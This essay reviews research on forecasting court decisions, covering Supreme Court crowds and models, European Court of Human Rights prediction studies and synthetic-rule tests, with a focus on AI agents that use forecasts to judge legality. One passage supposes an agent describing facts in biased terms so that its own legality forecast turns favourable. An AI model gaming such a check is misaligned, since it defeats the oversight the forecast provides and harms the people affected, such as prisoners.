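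The human crowd is FantasySCOTUS, an online league that the law professor Josh Blackman started in 2009. Its players have made hundreds of thousands of forecasts. The winner for the 2024 term, who spoke to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), has listened to every oral argument since 2022. In a later post on the same blog, *Justice Alito* (2026), Blackman writes that the best players have predicted up to 85% of cases correctly. He adds that interest in the league has faded, and that an AI agent can now forecast a case far more accurately than the algorithm he and his colleagues once spent hours preparing data for.

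Stiglitz's model predicted case outcomes more accurately than the crowd did, but it predicted individual votes less accurately. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, explains why accuracy on cases and accuracy on votes can differ. If the Court affirms 5–4, a forecaster who gets eight of the nine votes right but misses one member of the majority will forecast a reversal and get the case wrong. If the Court reverses unanimously, a forecaster who expected a 5–4 reversal gets the case right despite missing four votes.

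Another approach is to ask general-purpose language models for forecasts without training them on the Court's votes. Stiglitz reports that Haim and colleagues (2026) did this for the 2023 term, and that the models got between 76% and 82% of cases right, depending on the model. The human crowd did slightly better that term.

### How much one term can show

With so few cases, luck has a large effect on these percentages. For a forecaster that gets 80% of cases right in the long run, the 95% margin of error over a term of 60 cases is

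1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 60) ≈ 0.10,

or about ten percentage points either way. Stiglitz's 82% is therefore compatible with a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 72% to 92%, and both the crowd's 76% and the 73% from always answering "reverse" fall inside that range.

Comparing forecasters on the same cases is more precise, because only the cases in which they disagree matter. The model's lead over the crowd comes to about three cases. The evidence for the model would be strongest if they disagreed in only three cases and the model was right in all of them. Even then, if the two were equally good, the model would have a one in eight chance of that result. So the 2024 term doesn't show that the model forecasts cases better than people do.

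The crowd's lead over the model in predicting votes is based on about 500 votes, so it is less likely to be due to luck, although votes in the same case are far from independent. The crowd also had an advantage because its members could read commentary and change their forecasts until just before the decision, while the model's forecasts were final at the end of oral argument.

The model's advantage over the "always reverse" rule is also small. Stiglitz's figures imply that the model forecast an affirmance in only nine cases and was right in seven. In the other 47 cases, it forecast a reversal, as the rule does. Guessing by coin toss would get at least seven of nine cases right about 9% of the time. The model also missed eight of the 15 affirmances, including five of the six unanimous ones.

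A predictive agent compares a probability with a threshold, so it needs good calibration as well as accuracy. Stiglitz's model is fairly well calibrated. Its probabilities for votes were off by about six percentage points on average, and every case outcome it gave a probability of at least 75% occurred.

Its Brier score for cases was 0.16, where lower is better. For comparison, a forecaster who somehow knew the term's reversal rate in advance and gave every case a 73% chance of reversal would have scored

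0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 0.20.

The model's probabilities were therefore informative but rarely extreme. They averaged about 65% and roughly followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. On such a curve, only about 5% of forecasts, or about three cases in the term, are above 90%, and almost none are below 10%. An agent that needed to be 90% sure how the Court would rule would rarely have been sure enough. There were also too few forecasts this confident to check whether outcomes given a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time.

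### What the justices' questions give away

Stiglitz trained a second version of the model without information from oral argument. It predicted 71% of cases correctly, down from 82%, and 70% of votes, down from 74%. It got 40 cases right, one fewer than always answering "reverse" would have. The briefs, the lower court's decision and 14 terms of past votes still helped it forecast individual votes, but they didn't help it forecast case outcomes any better than that simple rule.

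Questions at oral argument improved the forecasts for Sonia Sotomayor, Ketanji Brown Jackson and Neil Gorsuch by ten points or more, but made little difference for Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas, Amy Coney Barrett and Brett Kavanaugh. In a sample of 28 cases that Chief Justice Roberts studied around the time he joined the Court, the side that faced more questions lost 86% of the time.

Prediction markets showed the same effect in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the case about whether a 1977 emergency powers law let the president impose sweeping tariffs. Traders on these markets buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 40 cents implies a 40% chance. Traders on the two largest markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, staked more than $10 million on the case.

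From September through October 2025, the price implied that the government had roughly a 35% to 50% chance of winning. It hardly moved when either side filed its main brief. The implied chance was about 40% on the morning of the oral argument, 5 November, and fell to 18% while the government's lawyer was answering the justices, before the other side's lawyers had spoken. It settled at around 25% and later rose briefly to the mid-30s.

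The government lost in February 2026, so the 25% forecast has a Brier score of 0.06 and the 40% forecast has a score of 0.16. The traders improved their forecast by listening, but one case can't show whether 25% was the right probability. A trader who said 5% would have scored better, and so would one who always gave Trump's side a 0% chance.

People also misread oral arguments. Feldman describes *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about "geofence" warrants, which police use to find out whose phones were near a crime. After the argument, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to allow the warrants. The Court then ruled 6–3 that obtaining the phone owner's location records was a search under the Constitution.

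### Legal reasons and facts about judges

Most of the inputs in these experiments fail the previous section's test for a legal ground, because a lawyer could not offer them to a judge as reasons.

A lawyer could not ask the Court to reverse because the decision came from a particular appeals court, the other side is an employer, or the lower court leaned left. A justice's past rate of reversals and the time since oral argument are not legal grounds for reversal either. The area of law and the presence of a constitutional claim do concern the law, but they describe the topic of a dispute and don't favour either side. Martin and colleagues call their own model "essentially nonlegal" for this reason.

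Oral argument contains both legal reasons and information about the justices. A justice might ask, in an impatient tone, why a statute says "false" if Congress also meant "misleading". The point about the wording is a legal reason that an agent could use no matter who raised it, while the impatience with the government's lawyer is a fact about the justice. Stiglitz's model used both kinds of information, so its results can't show how much each contributed.

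The statute in that example is real, and the model got two votes wrong in a case about it, *Thompson v. United States*. A man had been convicted of making false statements to a federal banking regulator. The model forecast that Alito and Thomas would vote to uphold the conviction, probably because they seldom side with criminal defendants. They voted to reverse because the statute covered false statements but not merely misleading ones. Stiglitz suggests that their commitment to the wording of statutes may have outweighed their usual scepticism of defendants.

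Ideology is more useful for forecasting the Court's best-known cases. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 90% of the cases decided in June, compared with 67% of those decided from March to May. The Court often leaves its most controversial decisions until June. Many of these divide the six conservative justices from the three liberals, which makes them easy to forecast even though lawyers tend to think of them as the hardest. The model got eight of the nine 6–3 decisions right but only six of the ten 7–2 decisions.

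Language models can rely too heavily on the justices' usual ideological alignment. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to forecast every case argued in the 2025 term. Much of the models' accuracy on votes reflected this alignment, not analysis of the particular case. The models also forecast too many ideologically divided decisions, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court later decided on narrow, technical grounds.

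That term also included *Trump v. Barbara*, in which the president tried to restrict birthright citizenship. Trump lost, though anyone who counted only the justices appointed by each party would have expected him to win. Feldman notes that justices from both ideological blocs supported the judgment.

These four models are no longer the latest, and Llama 3.1 is older still. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, 2026) reports that the leading AI systems had almost caught up with the best human forecasters on ForecastBench, which covers many subjects besides law. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) argues that AI has now overtaken them. Newer models may well forecast the Court better than these figures suggest, and they may rely less on ideology.

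The experiments so far support part of Holmes's case, because statistical models using facts that no court would accept as reasons can forecast the Supreme Court's decisions about as well as a group of experts can. The experiments don't show how well an agent would forecast decisions from legal grounds alone, because every model learned from the justices' votes and the human forecasters could use whatever information they liked. The experts in the 2002 experiment gave great weight to precedent, but most also said that the justices' policy preferences were important to their forecasts.

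The best evidence that legal grounds help predict decisions comes from technical cases about the powers of courts. Experts predicted these cases better than the statistical model did in 2002, and Stiglitz's model got 11 of 12 right in 2024. The samples are small, but the results fit the idea that doctrine matters more to the outcome when the justices have less at stake politically.

### Hard cases and everyday questions

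Supreme Court cases are even less typical of legal questions than other lawsuits are, because the Court often picks disputes in which precedents or statutes conflict. If forecasters get about 80% of these cases right, an agent could be far more accurate on everyday questions, such as whether it may forge a signature. These experiments don't measure accuracy on such questions.

On open questions, however, an agent would know less than the forecasters did. The start-up founder's agent, for example, has to determine whether it may copy material from other companies' websites. It has no briefs or justices' questions to interpret. It also has no lower court's decision, so it can't use the most helpful fact, that the Supreme Court usually reverses the decisions it agrees to review. It has to use the facts, the law and whatever it knows about judges in general to forecast whether a court would find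 a violation. Stiglitz's model without oral argument comes closest to testing this, but it still had a full set of briefs.

Stiglitz sees the federal appeals courts as the natural ones to study next. They decide many more cases than the Supreme Court, which would shrink the margins of error, and they have to follow its precedents, so doctrine should explain more of their decisions.

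## Forecasting the European Court of Human Rights

Most forecasts of the US Supreme Court start from facts about the case and the justices, while forecasts of the European Court of Human Rights usually start from a written account of what happened to the applicant, the person who brought the complaint. A computer uses the account to predict whether the state violated a particular article of the Convention. One complaint against Hungary, for example, raised the question whether cramped prison conditions amounted to inhuman or degrading treatment, which Article 3 forbids.

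An AI agent that assigned prisoners to cells would face the same question and would also have to start from a description of the facts, so these experiments look like a better test of a predictive agent than the American ones. The results also look better, with accuracy often around 80% and sometimes above 90%. But in most of the experiments, the input was an account of the facts that the court had published with its decision.

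### Predicting a decision from the judgment

Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues ran the first systematic experiment of this kind in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016). They collected 584 cases: 250 under Article 3, 80 under Article 6, which protects the right to a fair trial, and 254 under Article 8, which protects private and family life. The court had found a violation in half of the cases they selected, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

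The court's judgments set out the procedure, the facts, the relevant national law, the legal argument and the decision, in that order. Aletras and colleagues removed the decision and counted how often the 2,000 most common words and phrases appeared in the rest. They also grouped phrases that tended to appear in the same cases into 30 "topics". A standard machine-learning method, the support vector machine, then gave each phrase or topic a weight, positive if it pointed towards a violation and negative if it pointed away from one. The method learned these weights from 90% of the cases and predicted the outcomes of the other 10%. Aletras and colleagues did this ten times, with a different tenth of the cases to predict each time.

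Combining the topics with the section on the circumstances of the case gave the best results, an average of 79% correct. Some topics matched well-known patterns in the court's decisions, such as long prison sentences, which pointed away from a violation of Article 3. Others made less legal sense, such as one that pointed towards a violation of Article 6 and included the words "court", "applicant", "January" and "September".

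Predictions based on the circumstances alone were right in about 76% of cases, and those based on the legal argument alone in 62%. Aletras and colleagues saw this as some support for the legal realists' view that judges respond more to facts than to legal rules. But the comparison is unfair because 360 of the 584 cases had no separate section of legal argument in the data. Aletras and colleagues explain that these cases were inadmissible and so counted as non-violations, but only 292 cases were non-violations, so this can't explain all 360.

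A bigger problem is that the court itself writes the account of the facts and publishes it with the decision. Aletras and colleagues couldn't get the original applications or the parties' briefs, so they used the judgments as a stand-in, and they acknowledge that the court may have worded the facts to suit its conclusion. They argue that the effect is limited because the court mostly relies on facts established by national courts, it can't openly show bias, and the parties seldom dispute its summary.

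Even an accurate summary can give away the outcome. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) points out that the court may stress particular facts to show that a case resembles or differs from a precedent. When a state has a duty to take active steps to protect people, the court can emphasise either the authorities' failures or their efforts. Suppose one prisoner attacks another. The court might mention that two guards were watching 90 prisoners if it finds a violation, or that the guards checked the cell every hour if it finds none. Both statements could be true of the same prison, but a reader could guess the outcome from either.

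### Later cases and judges' surnames

A group at the University of Groningen tried the same methods on the same number of cases and on larger sets, and consistently got lower accuracy. They then ran a larger study covering nine articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, leaving out the court's legal argument because it sometimes includes the result. Their average accuracy was 75%, again with equal numbers of violations and non-violations.

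Balancing the cases in this way matters because the court finds a violation in a large majority of the cases it decides. Under Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, the group had 1,230 cases with a violation and 170 without, so a program that always answered "violation" would have been right 88% of the time.

In the main experiment, the program could learn from a 2016 case and then predict one from 2009. An agent can't learn from future cases, so the group also trained the program on cases up to 2013 and tested it on later ones. For the three articles with the most cases, accuracy fell from 77% with the years mixed to between 58% and 68%, and the longer the gap between the training and test cases, the worse it got. The program did almost as well as before on a mixed sample of the same reduced size, so having fewer cases to learn from wasn't the main reason for the drop. The group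 suggests that the law had changed along with society. For instance, Article 8 protects private correspondence, which looks very different today from how it did 40 years ago.

In a third experiment, a program given only the judges' surnames predicted the outcome correctly 65% of the time. The group concluded that the judges on a case strongly influence its outcome. This fits the realists' view, but the result has other possible explanations. The judge from the accused state always sits on the chamber that hears the case, so the surnames help identify the state. Judges also serve limited terms, so the surnames suggest roughly when the case was heard. A program could use both clues even if all the judges would have decided each case the same way.

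The experiment also used only each chamber's decision, not the individual votes. The Polish judge Lech Garlicki sat in 44 of the Article 13 cases, and the chamber found no violation in 38 of them. These counts don't show how he voted or whether a different judge would have changed any result.

Better evidence about individual judges comes from the French courts. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) used 18,937 appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. Models trained on one judge's past rulings predicted that judge's decisions better than a general model trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings. Zambrano chose child custody because French law gives judges very little guidance on it, so the effect is probably smaller where the rules are more detailed.

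An agent working for a government would know which state would be accused, though not which judges would hear the case. But the state would be the same for everything the agent did. A program that had learned that this state usually loses would forecast a higher chance of a violation for all of that state's acts, which wouldn't help the agent tell the lawful ones from the unlawful ones.

### Identifying, categorising and forecasting

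*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023) proposes separate names for three tasks that researchers had all been calling prediction.

Outcome identification means finding the decision in a text that contains it, as when a program reads "The Court has found a violation of Articles 8 and 14" and answers "violation". Outcome-based categorisation means sorting judgments by result using the parts that don't state the result, such as the facts. Outcome forecasting means predicting the decision using only information from before it was made. The 2016 experiment was mostly categorisation, although some versions included the legal argument, which could contain the answer.

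Categorisation can help researchers identify which facts tend to go with which results. It isn't useful for learning how a case ended, because anyone who has the judgment can read the decision. Testing a program on later years, as the Groningen group did, doesn't turn categorisation into forecasting if the program still uses facts taken from the later judgments.

*Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers on predicting court decisions around the world, at least 27 of which were about the European Court of Human Rights. Only 12 of the 171, about 7%, used data suitable for forecasting. Three more might have, but their data was private. Accuracy was much lower in the studies with suitable data. Only one of those that worked from text, for any court, got above 70%, whereas one paper that categorised the European Court's judgments reported 98%.

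### Forecasts from communicated cases

The European Court of Human Rights is unusual in publishing documents that make forecasting possible. When it takes an application seriously enough to want the government's reply, it sends the government a summary of the applicant's account and a list of questions. It publishes this document, called a communicated case, often years before the judgment. The question about Hungarian prisons comes from a communicated case.

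*JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a website that predicts the court's decisions from communicated cases. Each month, the system learns from all earlier cases and then predicts the latest ones. It also highlights the sentences that most affected its prediction. The paper reports an accuracy of 75%.

*Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) compared categorisation and forecasting on the same cases. One set of programs used the facts from the final judgment, while the other used the communicated case. Both classified cases by whether the court found a violation of at least one article. A case counted as "no violation" if the court rejected it as inadmissible after considering its merits.

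The study tested three programs: a support vector machine that counted words and phrases, and two neural networks based on BERT, a language model that represents each word according to the words around it. One of the networks was a version of a program by Chalkidis and colleagues (2019), which reads each paragraph of facts separately and then combines the results. In its original test, that program scored 0.82 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to violations and non-violations. That test also took the facts from judgments, so the program was categorising judgments rather than forecasting them.

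The table gives the accuracy of the best program in each year, next to that of always answering "violation".

| Year of decision | Cases | Always "violation" | Best program using the judgment's facts | Best program using the communicated case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 519 | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| 2019 | 540 | 58% | 92% | 67% |
| 2020 | 509 | 67% | 62% | 65% |

In 2018 and 2019, forecasting was about 20 percentage points less accurate than categorisation. It still beat the "violation" rule by eight or nine points, which is unlikely to be luck with more than 500 cases a year. In 2020, both methods did worse than the rule. Medvedeva and colleagues looked for the reason categorisation had become so much less accurate that year but didn't find one.

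The neural networks did much better than the word-counting program on the 2019 judgments, with accuracies of 90% and 92% against 79%, but slightly worse on the communicated cases from that year. Their advantage seems to have come mainly from clues that appear only in judgments. The 92% is especially suspicious because that network was given only the first eight paragraphs of facts, which are usually about the applicant and the procedure rather than the alleged violation.

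When Medvedeva and colleagues shortened the judgments' facts, which were slightly longer, to the length of the communicated cases, the word-counting program did about as well as before, so length doesn't explain the gap. They suggest that the court's ruling affects how it words the facts. Another reason is that a communicated case gives only the applicant's side, while a judgment also reflects the government's reply. Part of the gap may therefore come from useful evidence that arrived later, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this evidence from that of hints about the result.

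For a predictive agent, the most important error rate is how often a forecast that an act is lawful turns out to be wrong. In 2019, the court found a violation in 38% of the communicated cases where the word-counting program had forecast none. In 2020, the figure was 53%. An agent that treated these forecasts as permission to act would far exceed a 10% risk limit. As with the Supreme Court's cases, though, the error rate for everyday decisions should be much lower.

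The published cases are also a small and unusual sample. In 2015, the court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications and gave 891 judgments on the merits. It publishes almost nothing about the rejected applications, so a program has few clearly lawful acts to learn from.

The agent wouldn't have a communicated case either, because the court writes one only after someone complains. It would have to describe the facts itself, and its description could be biased toward its own conclusion, as the facts in a judgment can be. The prison agent, if it were planning to put a third prisoner in a cell for two, might describe this as "a short stay in shared accommodation" and get a favourable forecast. Its designers could reduce this risk by having a separate system write the description without being told which answer the agent prefers.

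### Clues that aren't legal reasons

Place names were among the strongest predictors in the Groningen group's study of nine articles of the Convention. Under Article 2, the right to life, the phrase "Chechen Republic" predicted a violation and "Bosnia and Herzegovina" predicted no violation. A lawyer could not offer either place name to the court as a reason, but could cite its many decisions about killings and disappearances in Chechnya as precedents if the facts were similar.

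Researchers disagree about whether to remove names and places from the case texts. Chalkidis and colleagues also tested their program on texts without them, so that it couldn't rely on who the applicant was or where they lived. Medvedeva and colleagues kept the names, arguing that some countries are known for violating particular rights and that the judges know this too. Keeping the names makes sense if the only goal is the most accurate forecast, but an agent that is supposed to forecast on legal grounds shouldn't rely on a country's name.

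*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* tries to make programs rely less on misleading clues and more on what legal experts consider important, and shows that the two can be hard to separate. Some patterns of facts, such as overcrowded prisons, are typical of particular countries, so a program that recognizes the country may seem to have learned about overcrowding. Deleting the country's name might not help, because the names of its courts and prisons would still identify it.

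### The right to a fair trial as a decision tree

Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) took a doctrinal approach and built a model of Article 6 by hand. It uses an "abstract dialectical framework", which works like a decision tree. The top question is whether the state violated the right to a fair trial. This question breaks down into the issues that the court considers, which break down into smaller questions until a user can answer each one with yes or no. A rule for each higher question works out its answer from the answers below it.

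Article 6 gives defendants the right to a free interpreter if they need one. If a defendant didn't speak the language of the court and had no interpreter, the user would answer that the defendant needed one and didn't get one. One rule would then lead to the conclusion that the defendant lacked one of the minimum rights of the defence, and another to the conclusion that the trial was unfair. Anyone who disagreed with the result could find the step they objected to, which they couldn't do with a list of 2,000 weighted phrases.

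The approach takes a lot of human work. People have to turn the court's decisions into questions and rules, update them when the law changes, and start again for each new article. Someone also has to answer the questions for each case.

Medvedeva and McBride argue that the model doesn't really predict anything, because only a judge can settle some of its questions with authority. For example, a user might have to say whether a lawyer had enough time to prepare, which could be the point in dispute. If the answers come from a published judgment, the court has already answered the hardest questions. High accuracy would then show that the rules describe the court's reasoning well, but not that the model can forecast a new case.

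This is a good objection to calling the model a forecaster, but it matters less for a doctrinal agent, which isn't trying to forecast and has to answer such questions anyway. A language model could answer them from a description of the facts, and the tree could then work out the result. This would save much of the work and keep the steps visible, but the result would only be as reliable as the language model's answers, and the difficult judgments would be hidden in a few of those answers.

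### Language models and freedom of expression

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on recent cases about Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. The court usually decides these cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression and whether the interference had a basis in law, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society.

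GPT-5.4 had to predict the result and write an assessment. In one version, it got only basic instructions. In another, it got a legal expert's description of the four steps, and in a third, it worked out the steps from the court's guide to Article 10. Three law students then rated its reasoning against the court's.

The court found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases in the main results, so always answering "violation" would have been right 77% of the time. GPT-5.4 was also right in 77% of cases with either kind of guidance, and in 82% without it, a difference of one case. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so the test can't show whether the model is better than always answering "violation".

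The test was also easier than forecasting, because GPT-5.4 received the facts from the judgment and a list of the precedents that the court had cited, and about half of the cases could have been in its training data. Even so, it didn't clearly beat the rule. But OpenAI has since released stronger models, and Raina and colleagues tested only one article.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated the assessments' thoroughness at an average of 3.95 with basic instructions and 4.45 with the expert's description. But these ratings were almost unrelated to whether the prediction was correct. Assessments that ended in a correct prediction averaged 4.27 and the others 4.20, and the correlation between thoroughness and correctness was 0.08.

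Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor measure of legal reasoning. That is sensible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. Nearly all the marks were close to the top of the scale, and the students agreed on the exact marks only slightly more often than chance would predict. Such marks could hardly distinguish good reasoning from bad, so they probably wouldn't reveal a link between reasoning and accuracy even if there is one.

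A more revealing example is *Tergek v. Türkiye*, in which a prison had withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The court accepted this because people could hide messages among the pages, and checking them all would have been too much work for the staff. GPT-5.4's assessments left out this practical point. One also suggested that the prison had acted without a legal basis, partly because of a Turkish ruling that a higher court had overturned. Neither side disputed the legal basis, but the facts given to the model didn't show this. A prison's own AI agent could have missed the same point, since it would have to decide before either side had made any arguments.

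*How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) provides a set of cases for testing predictions of how much the court awards for non-financial harm, such as distress, after it finds a violation. Such predictions would be more useful to Holmes's bad man than to a law-following agent.

The Groningen forecasts are a better guide than the GPT-5.4 test to how well a predictive agent would do, because they use documents from before the judgment. But they come from programs much weaker than today's language models, and the published results give their accuracy, not their calibration. Researchers could run a fairer test by asking a current model for the probability of a violation in cases that the court has communicated but not yet decided, then scoring the answers as the judgments came out. The model couldn't have seen the results, and there would be plenty of cases, since the court communicated 7,681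 applications in 2020 alone. The main drawback is that the researchers might have to wait years for the judgments.

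## Whether a correct forecast shows a grasp of the legal reasons

A program that forecasts court decisions correctly may have learned the legal rules, or only patterns that usually accompany them. It is hard to tell which from real judgments, because nobody has a complete list of what influenced the judges. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a rule, generating cases from it, and checking which parts of the rule a program learns.

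### A benefit with six conditions

Trevor Bench-Capon, who later worked on the decision tree for the right to a fair trial, ran an experiment of this kind in 1993. He used an imaginary welfare benefit that paid pensioners' costs of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, describe his results and repeat the experiment with newer software. A claimant had to meet all six conditions:

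- be of pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men
- have paid at least four of the last five contributions
- be married to the patient
- not be absent from the UK
- have no more than £3,000 in savings
- live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient was staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient was only visiting for treatment.

The last condition makes little practical sense, but it is a good test because the distance and the type of patient matter only in combination.

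Bench-Capon trained neural networks on records of 2,400 invented claimants, half of them eligible. Each record also contained 52 irrelevant numbers. The networks were right about 99% of the time on new claimants generated in the same way, yet they had not properly learned the conditions on age and distance. If a claimant met the five conditions other than distance, the networks approved the claim however far away the claimant lived.

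The networks could do this and still be accurate because the ineligible claimants failed an average of 4.1 conditions each. A 30-year-old with £8,000 in savings who isn't married to the patient fails three, so a network can reject the claim without using age. Bench-Capon showed that checking only four of the six conditions gave the right answer in 98.95% of cases.

He also generated a harder set of cases, in which every ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition. Accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. A network that applied four conditions perfectly and did not use the other two would have scored 83%, so these networks probably made errors on those four as well.

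A program's accuracy figure can hide the fact that it ignores a legal condition. For example, a benefit might be open to anyone who is at least 65 and lives within 50 miles of the hospital, while the program checks only age.

| Claimants | Number | Right answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old enough and near enough | 500 | Approve | Approve |
| Too young and too far away | 240 | Reject | Reject |
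| Too young only | 240 | Reject | Reject |
| Too far away only | 20 | Reject | Approve |

The program is right in 980 of 1,000 cases (98%), although it never uses the distance. If every claimant in the test is over 65 and half of them live too far away, its accuracy is 50%.

Those 20 mistakes could matter disproportionately for an AI agent, because an agent searches for a plan that works. Suppose it comes up with 100 unlawful plans for raising sales, and its forecaster correctly rejects 98 of them. The agent may well carry out one of the other two.

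### Testing and repairing one condition at a time

Steging and colleagues built one test for the age condition and another for the distance condition. In each test, 40,000 claimants met every other condition, so the right answer depended only on the one being tested. Networks that were right about 99% of the time on ordinary cases scored between 50% and 53% on age and 50% on distance.

Training the networks on about 20 times as many cases of the same kind helped only a little. Accuracy on ordinary cases rose to 99.8%, but on the two special tests it was still between 60% and 67%.

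Changing the training cases worked much better. When every ineligible claimant in a large training set failed exactly one condition, the simplest network scored 99% on age and 97% on distance. Its accuracy on ordinary cases was 99.6%, slightly lower than before, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have chosen the network trained on the original cases, despite its gaps.

The fix isn't always complete. Bench-Capon had tried the same change with his smaller training set, and his networks then began to use age, but with a pension age of about 45 for women and 50 for men.

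Steging and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the benefit with only the age and distance conditions, and the networks learned both almost perfectly even from ordinary cases. With only two conditions, many ineligible claimants failed just one. So these networks could learn the conditions, but whether they did depended on their training cases.

The problem also appeared with a real rule, the Dutch law on when people must pay for damage they have caused. Steging and colleagues described it with ten yes-or-no facts, which give 1,024 possible cases. Networks that learned from about a third of these got 98% to 99% of ordinary test cases right, but they largely ignored the requirement that the act be imputable to the person, for example through fault. Any one of three grounds meets this requirement, so it fails in only one of their eight possible combinations and seldom decides a case.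 On a test of this requirement alone, the networks scored 91% to 94%, while always answering "must pay" would have scored 87.5%.

A program may learn more from real lawsuits than from random cases, because the parties usually agree on most points and dispute one or two. But it could fail to learn a condition that people rarely dispute, even an important one.

### Whether programs rely on the right precedents

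Nobody can generate real cases from a known rule, so Valvoda and Cotterell used precedents as a check in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (2024). They trained four programs based on BERT to predict the European Court of Human Rights' decisions from the facts in its judgments, then worked out which past cases had most influenced each prediction.

Valvoda and Cotterell used an influence function, which estimates how the program's error on a new case would change if one past case counted slightly more in training. They could have measured a past case's effect by deleting it, retraining the program and seeing what changed, but repeating this for about 8,000 past cases would take far too long.

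They compared these influences with the precedents the court had cited, and with a much wider group of past cases about the same articles of the Convention. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The highest correlation was 0.18, for past violations in the wider group. For the cited precedents, the correlation was never above 0.013.

The second figure sounds damning, but it is partly a result of the method. If each past case counts simply as cited or not cited, and the court cites a share *p* of them, the highest possible correlation is

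√(3 × p × (1 − p)).

This is about 0.03 for a judgment that cites three cases out of 8,000, even if the program ranks those three first.

Cases that lawyers distinguish, by pointing to a difference that justifies another result, give better evidence of a weakness. The programs' influences had almost no relationship with these cases even in the wider group, where correlations ranged from −0.026 to 0.020. A doctrinal agent must be able to distinguish cases because most precedents resemble the new case in some ways and differ from it in others.

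The most accurate of the four programs also matched the precedents less closely than the least accurate one, with an overall correlation of 0.085 compared with 0.137. But four programs with similar accuracy are too few to establish a pattern, and the programs matched the precedents more closely in the cases they predicted correctly. The programs are also much older and weaker than today's language models.

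### Accuracy from knowing the judge

Other gains in accuracy come from learning about the judge. In the French custody experiment, Zambrano built separate models for 13 judges. The best scored 93% on F1, a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms, compared with 83% for the general model. The patterns a model learned from one judge didn't carry over to the others.

Some of what these models learned could still be legal reasons. For example, the French civil code lets judges consider the child's wishes, so a judge who always gives them great weight is applying the code.

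The ten-point gap also doesn't measure the typical gain, because it compares the best judge's model with the general one. Each judge's model was tested on only about 60 to 165 rulings. A language model had extracted the facts from the judges' own rulings, so the models could have learned how a particular judge describes a family before ruling for the mother.

People who run AI agents may not be legally allowed to use such models. French law forbids reusing judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions, with a penalty of up to five years in prison, so Zambrano replaced the names with random words. Someone who used an agent to predict the decisions of named French judges could commit a crime, even if they only wanted to find out what the law requires.

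### What a forecast says about one case

Prakken (2024) argues in *What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?* that a program's accuracy on test cases doesn't establish how likely it is to be right in a particular case, even if the test cases were a fair sample. If a program that was right in 85% of test cases predicts that a tenant will win, it doesn't follow that the tenant has an 85% chance of winning. In Prakken's example, 98% of Italians eat pasta at least once a week, and Claudia is Italian but has a pasta allergy. Anyone who knows about the allergy should ignore the 98% when estimating how likely she is to eat pasta every week.

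Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Claudia belongs both to the class of Italians and to the much smaller class of Italians with a pasta allergy, and the two classes lead to very different answers. *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* (Bex and Prakken, 2021) applies the point to judges, who always know more about a case than the result a program predicted.

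They imagine a program that is always right in clear cases and often wrong in hard ones. If three-quarters of cases are clear and the program gets 40% of the hard ones right, its overall accuracy is

0.75 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.85.

An overall accuracy rate of 85% understates how reliable the predictions are in clear cases and overstates it in hard ones. To find out which kind of case it is, the judge has to study it, and by then no longer needs the prediction.

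Many programs give a probability for each case, but Bex and Prakken argue that a program can be very confident and wrong. They conclude that a prediction helps a judge only if it comes with a legal justification, and that only the justification should then count. In *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2021), they accept that relying on predictions might reduce errors in the long run, but say this would justify the practice only if lawyers came to value fewer errors above justice in the individual case.

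This argument is weaker against a predictive agent than against a judge who consults a program. The agent can use all the information it has in its forecast, including the equivalent of Claudia's allergy. Its developers can check its calibration separately for clear and hard cases, which would reveal the flaw in the example's program. A doctrinal agent that answers 85% of test questions correctly also has the same difficulty with its next question.

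Prakken also argues that similar wording does not make two texts legally similar, and this point is harder to answer. A letter giving a tenant 29 days to leave looks almost identical to one giving 30 days, but if the statute requires 30, only the second letter is valid.

### Reasons that judges leave out

Systems that learn doctrine from published opinions may also miss the judges' real reasons, because the opinions may not contain them. *Super-Dicta* (Cox 2025) argues that opinions would be incomplete even if every judge were honest and conscientious, whereas people usually attribute the gaps to bias or politics.

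In Cox's example, a judge thinks a defendant's copying is equally likely to be "fair use", which US law permits, or infringement. The judge could rationally decide by flipping a coin. If the defendant wins, the opinion will explain why the copying was fair use, but the judge will have ruled that way because the arguments seemed evenly balanced and the coin landed tails.

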